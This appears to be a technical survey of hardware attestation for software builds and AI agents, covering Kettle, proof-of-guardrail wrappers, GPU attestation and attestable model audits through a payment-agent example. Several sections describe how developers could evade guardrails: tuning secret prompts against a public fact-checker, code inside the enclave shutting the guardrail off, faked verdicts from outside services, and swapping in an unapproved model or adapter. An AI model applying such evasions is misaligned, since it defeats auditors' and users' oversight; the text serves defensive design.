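Some software will remain hard to reproduce, and a company may not want to give outsiders its source. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the build once inside a TEE and having the hardware sign a statement that links the source to the result. This would address attacks like the one on SolarWinds in 2020, in which attackers altered the company's software on its build server without changing the source repository.

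A build runs scripts that come with the project, and a malicious script could misreport which source it used. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore run the build in a sandbox inside the TEE. A separate program outside the sandbox records the source's digest before any project code runs, and rejects any later digest. When the build finishes, this program requests a hardware report on the source, the result and the build environment.

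Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe an open-source system of this kind for SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, developed by the company Confidential.ai. If the payment company used Kettle to build its agent's image, the process would run as follows:

1. The developers commit the source, with a lockfile that gives the version and hash of every dependency. They send the commit's identifier and a nonce to a build host.
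2. The host starts a new confidential VM from a published Kettle image. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the operating system and Kettle itself.
3. Kettle fetches the source and dependencies, and stops if any hash differs from the lockfile.
4. Kettle combines the digests of the source, lockfile, dependencies and compilers in a hash tree.
5. The project's normal build tools produce the image, and Kettle hashes it.
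6. Kettle writes a provenance document listing the inputs, the hash tree's root, the image's digest and details of the build. The document follows SLSA, an industry standard for recording where software came from.
7. Kettle requests an attestation report with this value:

   REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(provenance document) ‖ nonce

8. The host returns the image, the provenance document and the report.

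The hardware's signature on the report therefore also covers the provenance document, so Kettle does not need its own signing key, which someone could steal. If the host swaps the image after the build, the new image's hash will not match the one in the document. If the host also edits the document, the document's hash will not match REPORT_DATA.

Kettle certifies the hash of a file, whereas the auditor needs a launch measurement. Someone must still run sev-snp-measure on the finished files. The auditor then has two reports, one from the build and one from the payment, and can follow the evidence from the examiner's source to the record R:

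| What the auditor takes | What it must match |
|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT in the build report | A Kettle release that the auditor trusts |
| First half of REPORT_DATA in the build report | Hash of the provenance document |
| Source commit in the provenance document | The commit that the examiner approved |
| Image digest in the provenance document | Hash of the image files |
| Measurement computed from the image files | MEASUREMENT in the payment report |
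| First half of REPORT_DATA in the payment report | Hash of R |

Kettle offers a confidential mode for a company that wants to hide its source from the build host. The host puts the company's nonce in HOST_DATA at launch, and Kettle creates a key for an encrypted connection. Kettle then requests a report with a digest of the key and the nonce in REPORT_DATA. The company checks this report before sending any code, and afterwards the host sees only encrypted traffic.

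### Performance and weak points

Arko and Asad analyze attacks on Kettle but report no experiments or timings. The closest figures come from Hugenroth and colleagues, who tested their system on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated machines. Starting the build environment took about 42 seconds. They built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. The builds took a total of 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary host and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, about 14% longer. A stricter sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. Kettle's times could differ, but delays of this size would hardly matter for an agent that the company rebuilds every few weeks.

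Kettle lacks the inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as future work. The project's scripts run in the same virtual machine as Kettle, so a malicious script that gained control of the machine could invent a provenance document and request a report on it. That report would show Kettle's genuine measurement. A payment image that lets its operator choose REPORT_DATA has the same weakness. Arko and Asad write that the chain of evidence doesn't depend on their planned hardening, which is true only if no script can reach the device that issues reports. Until Kettle has a sandbox, the examiner should read the build scripts, including those of the dependencies, as carefully as the agent itself.

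The paper is also inconsistent about whether Kettle cuts the network connection after loading the inputs. One passage describes Kettle doing this, but another lists it as not yet implemented. If the connection stays open, a build script could download extra code that doesn't appear in the provenance document.

### When the source stays secret

The examiner has read the payment agent's source, but the auditor may want evidence beyond the examiner's word. Imamura proposes a second TEE program that runs automated checks on the source and signs the results. Its report contains a digest of the source, the settings of the checks and their verdicts. A report from the build contains a digest of the source it used and the measurement of the finished program. If the two digests match and the running agent has that measurement, the auditor knows, without seeing the code, that the agent was built from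 source that produced those verdicts.

Imamura's prototype used Intel SGX to run Bandit, which scans Python programs for common security mistakes. A scanner like this would probably not detect that someone had removed the rule about managers. The auditor would learn more from a test that submits a large payment without consent and checks that the agent refuses it. The company could also run twenty checks and present only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which checks they require.

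### Who vetted the build environment?

The evidence for the agent now depends on Kettle's measurement, which is also only an identifier. Arni (2025), who describes another hardware-attested build system, notes that a verifier can recognize the right program only if it compiled the program originally or compiles it again.

Arko and Asad address this by making Kettle itself reproducible. Anyone can rebuild a release from the published source with StageX, a set of build tools designed to give identical results, and compare its measurement with the published one. The main practical advantage is that the company's agent no longer has to be reproducible as long as Kettle is, and one careful examination of Kettle is enough for every project that uses it.

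Anyone who rebuilds Kettle still has to trust the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even when their source code is clean. If Kettle's tools included such a compiler, every rebuild would produce the same measurement and contain the same backdoor.

Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly, starting from as little existing software as possible. They also suggest running the same build on machines from several hardware makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all the machines produce the same bytes, a backdoor in one maker's hardware cannot have altered the result. This doesn't help against a bad compiler that they all use.

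Dependencies raise the same problem. Kettle's document might correctly list 200 packages that nobody has read. In the forum thread *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds*, a commenter asked why anyone should trust a particular dependency. Hardware attestation cannot show that a dependency deserves trust. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to a similar build system, also says that readers still need code audits. The auditor relies on people who have read the code, and uses the build evidence to confirm that the same code ran.

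### Updating the list of approved measurements

Every change to the kernel, ramdisk or command line invalidates the expected value, as Murik and Franke pointed out in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, so pins must be kept up to date. The measurement also depends on the host's firmware and the number and type of virtual processors, so one version of the agent can have many valid measurements. If the company runs the agent on machines with two, four or eight virtual processors, uses two processor types, and the host has two firmware versions in use, the auditor needs 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 values.

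Arko and Asad recommend an allow-list that gives each measurement with its release, platform and minimum firmware version. A verifier can then accept a given release or any later one. Where the host supports identity blocks, the examiner can sign approvals instead of sending out new values.

The list also needs dates. Suppose the examiner approves version 1 of the agent in March and discovers in June that it ignores the rule about managers for invoices in foreign currencies:

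| Version | Approved from | Approved until | Reason for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | 10 June | Ignores the consent rule for foreign currencies |
| 2 | 8 June | Still approved | None |

If the examiner deleted version 1, every honest record from the spring would fail a later audit. If version 1 stayed on the list without an end date, the company could keep using it. The auditor should compare the dates on the list with when the bank received its copy of the report, not with the date written in the record.

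A report from May still shows that version 1 produced the record. The auditor can no longer infer from it that a manager approved a payment in dollars, and so has to check those payments against the system managers use to approve them. A flaw that let outsiders log in or choose REPORT_DATA would be more serious. It would put every record from version 1 in doubt, including those from before June, since the company may have known about the flaw before the examiner did.

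Phala, a confidential computing provider, gives its attestation evidence an expiry time. Its verifiers must check that the evidence has not expired and that the source repository is the one they expect. This suits a customer who is about to send data to a running service. An auditor working months later would instead have to check that the evidence was valid on the day of the payment.

### Public logs of measurements

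With a private list, the company could also bribe the examiner, or steal the examiner's signing key, and give the auditor a reference value for a special image that nobody else has seen. The auditor's checks would all pass, and the examiner's other clients would have no reason to suspect anything.

A public log makes this harder to hide. The log is an append-only list, organized as a hash tree, that anyone can read. Its operator can prove that a measurement is in the log, and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If the auditor accepts only measurements from the log, the company has to publish the special image's measurement. Anyone who follows the log can then ask which source code the image came from. The log doesn't stop a bad image from running, and it is a deterrent only if people read it.

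Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, describes a working example in *Attestation architecture*. For each release, an automated workflow on GitHub builds the image and records its signed measurements in Sigstore, a public log for software signatures. Tinfoil cannot then change the image without publishing a new measurement. But the signature identifies a GitHub workflow, so a verifier has to trust GitHub to have run the build honestly. With a report from a system like Kettle, the verifier could trust the hardware maker instead.

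Hugenroth and colleagues would let the log hold signed audits of particular source commits and revocation notices for faulty images or hardware, as well as measurements. Examiners could publish the audits, and vendors could publish the notices. A verifier would then ask for recent proof that someone had audited the source and that nobody had revoked the image. Once an approval was withdrawn, the company could no longer produce a recent proof, so it could not keep presenting the old approval.

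The log's operator could still cheat by showing the auditor one version of the log and everyone else another. The usual defense is independent witnesses who sign the log's latest root only if it extends the one they signed before. If the auditor requires signatures from several witnesses, the operator has to corrupt enough of them to maintain two versions. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that enough honest witnesses exist, and an auditor would have to check whether that is true of the log in question.

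## Proving that a guardrail ran

So far, the examiner in the payment case has read the whole agent. Many developers would refuse to show theirs, because the prompts (their written instructions to the model) are trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders vet only the guardrail, the software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break a rule. The rest of the agent stays private, and each answer comes with signed evidence that the guardrail ran.

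The proposal targets false advertising. Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describes an invented firm, ALICE, that promises fact-checked answers from its financial assistant. ALICE has secretly switched off the fact-checker and told the model to promote the firm's own stock. A customer advised to buy the stock cannot discover either change.

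### A private agent in a public wrapper

The guardrail is part of a wrapper, a public program that controls everything entering and leaving the agent. The system works as follows:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The measurement stays the same.
3. A user sends an input x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response r.
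4. The wrapper requests a signed attestation document that contains the measurement and this value:

   d = Hash(x, r)

5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one expected for the public wrapper, and hashes x and r to check d.

Loading anything unmeasured after launch is normally a weakness. Here it is deliberate, and acceptable only if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper.

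The payment company could put its rule about managers in a public wrapper and keep its prompts for reading invoices private. The examiner would vet the wrapper once, and the company could then rewrite the prompts every day without another examination.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. Its language model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenClaw can reach a model only through a small server inside the TEE, and this server applies the guardrail to all inputs, tool calls and outputs.

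The Telegram version has a weaker binding. The model requests a document by calling a tool with its answer as the parameter, and the signed data doesn't include the user's input. A developer could therefore take a harmless answer to one question and present it as the answer to another.

The signed answer may also differ from the one in the chat. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 into a new crypto token. The agent claims the document covers its exact answer, but the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole" while the chat message begins "No. You should not put the entire". The model probably wrote the answer twice, once for the tool and once for the user. The wrapper could avoid both problems by hashing the user's question together with the message it sends.

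### Trusting Amazon instead of AMD

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are locked-down virtual machines attached to an ordinary rented server. Amazon's hypervisor generates the attestation document, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, so Sahara AI's claim that a hypervisor cannot forge the document cannot be true of Nitro. The paper lists the hypervisor among the things a user must trust.

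*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that AWS owns both the signing key and the infrastructure, so users have to trust AWS completely. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison of cloud providers for the same reason.

| | Nitro Enclaves | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the wrapper? | Amazon's hypervisor | AMD Secure Processor |
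| Whose certificates support the signature? | Amazon's | AMD's |
| Must the user trust the hypervisor? | Yes | No |
| Where does the hash of x and r go? | A field called user_data | REPORT_DATA |
| Does the signed data include the time? | Yes | No |
| What does the measurement cover on AWS? | The whole enclave image | The firmware |
| How does a verifier recognize debug mode? | The measurements are all zeros | The DEBUG bit is 1 |

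The basic argument also applies to SEV-SNP. A user who knows what a measured wrapper does can trust it to run the guardrail, whether Amazon or AMD signs the measurement. With SEV-SNP, the user would not have to trust the hypervisor. But on AWS's standard SEV-SNP machines the evidence would be weaker, because the wrapper would be on the disk, which is not measured. Including the wrapper in the measurement would require measured direct boot and dm-verity. An auditor who suspects the payment company but trusts Amazon may reasonably prefer the Nitro version.

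Users of the Nitro version also need to check the right measurements. PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 covers the kernel and boot files, and PCR2 covers the application files. Sahara AI's instructions mention only PCR2. A developer could leave the guardrail's files alone and install a boot program that alters them in memory, and PCR2 would still match.

Trail of Bits recommends checking all three. PCR0 is almost enough on its own, but its formula joins the parts of the image without marking where each part ends. Someone could therefore move bytes from one part to the next without changing PCR0, although the reviewer knew of no way to exploit this. The boot files are also hard to vet. The reviewer found three different hashes for the boot program that Amazon installs on its servers, the copy in Amazon's code repository, and a version built from source.

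### Tampering tests, delays and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What they changed | Which check failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of the response | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the verification software compares the right values. Any sound hash and signature scheme would give the same results. None of the tests involved the harder case of a hostile agent inside an unmodified wrapper.

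The researchers then timed two guardrails. The first, Llama Guard 3, is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They ran it on examples from ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations. The second, Loki, is an open-source fact-checker that picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. They ran it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
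|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (ToxicChat) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%, although the mean of these four figures is about 30%. Response times also varied widely. The ToxicChat examples took 2.8 seconds on average in the enclave, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

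Producing an attestation document took another 98 milliseconds, and the user could check it in about 5 milliseconds. The total time for writing and fact-checking an answer rose from about 17.9 to 22.8 seconds, and the document added less than half a percent to that total. Most of the delay came from encryption and from routing network traffic through proxies.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The difference is mainly because an enclave has to keep its operating system and all its software in memory. A confidential VM that reads from a verified disk would avoid this expense.

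### How often the guardrail is wrong

Jin and colleagues also measured how accurate the two guardrails were. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were actually safe. Their published rates imply roughly these results for 1,000 examples:

| | Guardrail passes it | Guardrail flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 688 | 85 |
| Unsafe | 104 | 123 |

The wrapper could get a valid attestation document for each of the 792 examples that passed, including the 104 unsafe ones. A user who took the document as proof of safety would be wrong about 13% of the time. Loki did better at catching false statements, finding 81% of them, but 26% of the statements it judged factual were false.

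Nobody was trying to fool the guardrails in these tests. A malicious developer would try, and would have an advantage because the guardrail must be public for users to vet it. ALICE could run the same fact-checker privately, try different wordings until a misleading recommendation passed, and put that wording in its secret prompt. The measurement would stay the same, and every attestation document would still be valid. A secret guardrail would be harder to fool, but users could not find out what it checked.

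The researchers advise users to insist on guardrails that the research community has judged to be best practice, based on shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them. They expect most users to rely on that judgment instead of reading the code. This should exclude guardrails that do almost nothing, but it offers less protection against a developer who can practice on the approved guardrail without limit.

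### When the private agent can run code

The private agent might also bypass the guardrail. Any code it includes runs inside the TEE and could shut the guardrail down. That code could also get a genuine attestation document for any text, because the prototype's attestation server accepts any data. *ClawGuard*, Jin's announcement of the prototype, says the assurance holds only if nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, and lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

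The paper's remedy is to accept only prompts that the computer cannot execute. The wrapper treats whatever the developer loads as text and passes it to the model. Text can only influence what the model writes, which the guardrail checks. It cannot by itself stop a program or open a network connection. The payment company could load the instruction "treat invoices from this supplier as urgent", but not a script that reads the invoices.

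This remedy also requires limits on the model's tools. If the wrapper gives the model a command line, the company can again run code by telling the model to do so in a plain English prompt. The examiner therefore has to check whether any tool can change the guardrail or reach the attestation server.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) examines a related problem on Intel TDX. KNOX checks each tool call before it runs, but a compromised tool's own code can make operating system requests that the checker cannot detect. In a test of 100 forbidden actions, the checker alone stopped 74. Adding Linux restrictions on which system requests and files the agent could use stopped all 100. The hardware report does not directly show that these restrictions were in place, so a verifier has to trust that the measured software applied them.

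SEV-SNP's privilege levels offer another way to contain an agent that runs code. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts agents at level 2 and the program that checks their actions at level 1, so that the processor would stop an agent from altering the checker. The prototype did not yet separate the levels, so its tests do not show that this protection works. The paper estimates that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Omega also measures the agent's code when the code loads and includes the result in its evidence.

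### A check that ran and an output that is safe

Proof that a check ran does not prove that the output is safe, and the gap between the two depends on the rule. Suppose the wrapper refuses any payment above 10,000 euros without a consent signed with a manager's key. A program can apply this rule exactly. If the wrapper is sound and the agent cannot bypass it, an attestation document for a payment of 48,000 euros shows that the wrapper found a valid consent. The payment could still be a mistake, because the manager may have believed a false invoice.

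To enforce a rule against misleading advice, a guardrail has to make a judgment that may be wrong. KNOX uses both exact checks and judgments. Its exact checks, such as whether a tool call matches the agreed plan, made no errors in the tests. For compliance with privacy law, it uses a language model as a judge. The judge blocked between 81.8% and 100% of the forbidden disclosures, depending on which model ran the agent, and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. KNOX's evidence identifies the judge and includes its verdict. A regulator can therefore test the same judge on other cases to estimate how often it errs, but cannot tell from the evidence whether a particular verdict was right.

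Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm exists that decides whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a payment limit, but when a policy has none, better engineering cannot remove all the guardrail's errors.

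### Calls to models outside the enclave

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 both ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called them through APIs (interfaces through which programs use a remote service), and reached Llama Guard through the OpenRouter service. The measured image therefore contained the code that requested a safety verdict, but not the model that produced it. If the outside service had returned "safe" every time, the attestation document would have been the same.

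| Question about an outside call | What a verifier can learn |
|---|---|
| Which service should the wrapper contact, and how? | The public code specifies this |
| Did that service really answer? | Only if the wrapper checks the service's certificate |
| Which model produced the answer? | Nothing beyond the service's own word |
| Was the answer correct? | Nothing |

An enclave has no network connection of its own, so its traffic passes through the parent server, which the developer controls. Without the certificate check, the developer could intercept the request to Llama Guard and send back a favorable verdict. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can prevent this by using an encrypted connection and certificate pinning (accepting only a certificate chosen in advance). Trail of Bits cautions in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) that linking an enclave to an outside service creates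 new threats even when one company runs both, and that some operational risks remain when the cryptography is correct.

Loki also depends on the web pages it finds by searching. The attestation document can show that the fact-checker ran, but those pages may be false, and ALICE could have published some of them.

KNOX runs its own judge on a protected graphics processor instead of using an outside one, and includes a hash of the judge's weights, the numbers that define the model, in the evidence. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust the outside services. The payment company can avoid the problem for its most important rule by writing it as ordinary code inside the wrapper. The wrapper would then block any large payment that lacked a manager's consent, whichever model had recommended it.

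## Proving which model answered

The payment agent's rule about managers can be ordinary code, but the agent still needs a language model to read invoices and judge whether they are genuine. Suppose the examiner tested model A, which spots most forged invoices, and the company later switched to model B, which is cheaper but misses many. The auditor needs evidence of which model read a particular invoice. Cryptographers can prove this without trusted hardware, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, that makes the model several orders of magnitude slower.

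### Why the launch measurement omits the model

A model consists mostly of its weights. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 whose 8 billion weights take up 15 GB, and the largest models have more than a hundred times as many weights. Operators usually load the weights from a disk or the network once the machine is running, after the Secure Processor has finished measuring. The software then copies them to a GPU (graphics processor), a separate device whose memory AMD's launch measurement doesn't cover.

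Some designers also leave the model out of the image on purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends an image that contains only a generic loader, a program that receives a model and runs it. Everyone involved has to be able to inspect the image, so it cannot contain the model owner's secrets. One loader can serve many models, and MEASUREMENT is the same for all of them.

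### Identifying the weights

One remedy is to put a hash of the weights in a file that the launch measurement covers. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation Report* describes a commercial service that measures docker-compose.yaml, the file that lists which programs to run and with what settings. If that file contained the hash of model A's weights, and the measured code rejected any other weights, switching to model B would change MEASUREMENT. Listing only the model's name or download address would not help, because the company could change the weights without changing either.

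The loader can instead hash the weights after launch and include the hash in the data that the hardware signs. MEASUREMENT then identifies the loader, and that hash identifies the model. This suits a company that changes models often, since the examiner doesn't have to approve a new image each time.

A model's owner can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a Key Broker Service that checks attestation evidence before it releases a key. This protects the weights from theft, but it is weak evidence of which model answered, because the same loader may accept other weights. If the payment company runs the key service, it can release the key to any machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the service's access rules can decrypt the weights.

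| Method | Where the auditor finds the model's identity | How the company could still use model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in the measured configuration | MEASUREMENT | Swap the weights, if no measured code checks them |
| Hash computed by the loader | REPORT_DATA, or a record whose digest it contains | Swap the weights after the loader hashes them, if the loader allows it |
| Key release | The key service's log | Give the loader model B, with or without encryption |

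Besides the main weights, the hash has to cover the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model takes as input, and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. The company could leave model A's weights unchanged and add an adapter that makes the model treat one supplier's invoices as valid. An auditor who compared only the hash of the main weights would miss the change.

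### What a GPU report covers

A correct hash shows which weights the loader had, but the GPU does most of the computing, and the host may be able to read or change an ordinary GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-center GPUs have a confidential computing mode that blocks the host's access to GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM.

The GPU also produces its own attestation report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains the process:

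1. NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. The GPU derives an attestation key from its secret and the measurements of its firmware.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any of them is no longer valid.
4. The GPU supplies a signed report that identifies its firmware and driver.
5. If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state.

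According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the signed data includes a nonce. The attestation report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs in confidential mode, but it does not identify the model, because two different models would produce the same GPU measurements.

The protection also depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs, and that the newer Blackwell chips fix both problems. But *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running groups of confidential VMs, says that confidential mode does encrypt the H100's memory. An auditor who worries about physical attacks should not assume that the H100's memory is encrypted.

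Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential mode. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs and found that the mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

### Tying the two reports together

As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, a verifier needs both the processor's report and the GPU's. Suppose the company has two servers, and the vetted image doesn't insist on a confidential GPU:

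| | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | Runs the vetted image | Runs any image |
| GPU | Ordinary | H100 in confidential mode |
| Report that the company submits | AMD's report on the VM | NVIDIA's report on the GPU |
| Is the signature genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it process the invoice? | Yes | No |

A verifier that checks the reports separately will accept both. But the invoice goes through the ordinary GPU on server 1, where the company could alter the model or its answer. Sending both servers the same nonce doesn't help, because the company can pass it to each of them.

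The guest must therefore include something from the GPU's report in its own report. Secret Network's machines fill REPORT_DATA with the fingerprint of their TLS certificate, which identifies them on the network, followed by the nonce from the GPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes an Intel version that puts the GPU's report in the user data of the processor's report. On SEV-SNP, REPORT_DATA holds only 64 bytes, so the guest would have to use a digest of the GPU's report.

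Even then, the company could read the nonce in server 1's report and ask server 2's GPU for a report with the same nonce. To prevent this, the vetted code has to check the GPU's report before it uses the GPU, and then make sure it keeps communicating with that GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on SPDM, a standard protocol that the guest and the GPU use to establish secret session keys at startup. If the company later redirected the traffic to an ordinary GPU, that GPU would not have the keys.

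Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to prove that their design resists forged and replayed evidence. The proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one unit, so it assumes the link between them is sound. It also does not cover an attacker who physically swaps the GPU.

### One answer, from prompt to record

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". That may be enough for a customer who only wants to know that a service is safe before sending it private data. The auditor, however, has to connect the startup evidence to one answer the model gave months ago.

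The design that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) announced, which Anthropic developed with the security company Pattern Labs, shows what is missing. Suppose the payment agent asks a model whether an invoice matches its purchase order. With the options that best protect the prompt, the design works as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key management service.
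2. The host starts the loader in a TEE. The loader creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation document that contains the public key.
3. The key service checks the document, encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
4. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.
5. The agent checks the loader's attestation document and encrypts its question with the public key in it.
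6. The loader decrypts the question, runs the model and returns the encrypted answer: "Yes, they match."

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed this system to keep the weights and the conversation secret, and they don't describe a signed record of each answer. After step 6, the agent has good reason to believe that an approved loader answered. But the auditor has only the company's own log of the question and answer, and an attestation document that would look the same if model B had answered.

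The loader could produce the missing evidence with a few additions. When it loads the model, it would compute m, a hash of the weights, the tokenizer and any adapter, and refuse to load another model until it restarts. It would also compute g, the digest of the GPU's report. For each question, it would write a record R containing the question, the answer, m, g and a nonce N from the bank. It would then request a hardware report with the same binding as before:

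REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(R) ‖ N

The auditor can now check each part of the claim that model A answered:

| What the auditor checks | What could be wrong if it doesn't match |
|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT equals the vetted loader's value | The loader may have lied about the model |
| m equals the hash of model A | Model B answered |
| g equals the digest of a valid GPU report | The answer may have come from an unprotected GPU |
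| SHA-256(R) equals the first half of REPORT_DATA | Someone changed the question or the answer |
| N equals the bank's nonce | The record belongs to another payment |

Producing a hardware report for each answer is practical, since even the slower Nitro attestations that Jin and colleagues timed take much less time than a model usually takes to write an answer.

The design also allows a weaker arrangement in which the service provider decrypts the question and forwards it to the TEE. The provider could then change "Does this match?" to "Say that this matches". The agent could detect the change by comparing the question it sent with the one in the record, which is the question that reached the loader.

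Suitable hardware is already available. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system on SEV-SNP with an H100, and Google Cloud supports Apple's Private Cloud Compute with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing.

### Linking a test score to the model

The auditor may not know whether model A is any good at spotting forged invoices. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to attach a test score to the hash of a model:

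1. A model developer and a tester each send encrypted files to a TEE. The developer sends the weights, and the tester sends the test program and its questions.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a signed statement in a public log. It links the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
3. Later, another TEE fetches the statement and loads a model. If the model's hash differs from the one in the statement, the TEE shuts down.
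4. For each question from a user, the TEE signs the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score.

The developer never sees the test and so cannot train the model on its questions. In the payment case, a tester could prepare several hundred forged invoices and reuse them on the next model.

In the description, the hardware's signature in step 2 covers the score, but in the pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the test, and the TEE publishes the score separately. With the pseudocode's version, someone could replace the score without invalidating the signature, so a working system should follow the description.

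Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They quantized the model to fit it into memory, storing each weight less precisely, in about 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| | Enclave | Similar processor without an enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
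|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers in a safety test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for the processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times the cost of the GPU, so most of the difference came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and NVIDIA's later measurements suggest it could be much lower.

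A developer can also test a quantized model and then deploy the original. The TEE signs a statement that the quantized model came from the original, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantized model scored lower than the original on MMLU, partly because of other differences in the setup. The auditor should prefer a score for the exact weights that processed the invoice. Even then, a model that catches 95% of forged invoices may have missed this one.

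### The cost of hashing models and tests

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a similar system with Intel TDX and an H100. For a test, the virtual machine includes these items in the signed data:

- hashes of the model and its tokenizer
- a hash of the test questions
- a hash of the score
- the GPU's attestation

For a single answer, it signs hashes of the question and the answer instead of the test and score. In a chat, it also signs a hash of the earlier messages, because they affect what the model writes next.

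A large set of test questions may not fit in protected memory. If the virtual machine hashed the file on disk and read it again later, the host could change the file in between. The system therefore hashes each question at the moment it reads it. Programs often read data in random order, so the combined hash must not depend on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues get this property by multiplying the hashes:

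total = h(d1 ‖ 1) × h(d2 ‖ 2) × h(d3 ‖ 3), modulo a large prime

Here d1 to d3 are the questions, and each hash also includes the question's position. The order in which the program reads the questions doesn't affect the total. But if the program requests question 1 and the host supplies d2, the first factor becomes h(d2 ‖ 1) and the total changes.

These are the running times for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the hashing and attestation:

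| Task | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes | 2.6% |
| MMLU, questions on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes | 12.6% |
| Proof for a single prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Chat test with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 12.8% |

The paper reports smaller percentages, such as 66% for a single prompt, because it divides the added time by the new total instead of the original time. Hashing took about 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 seconds for the 50-prompt test, so nearly all of that time was spent hashing the model rather than the text. A practical service would have to hash the model once and reuse the result.

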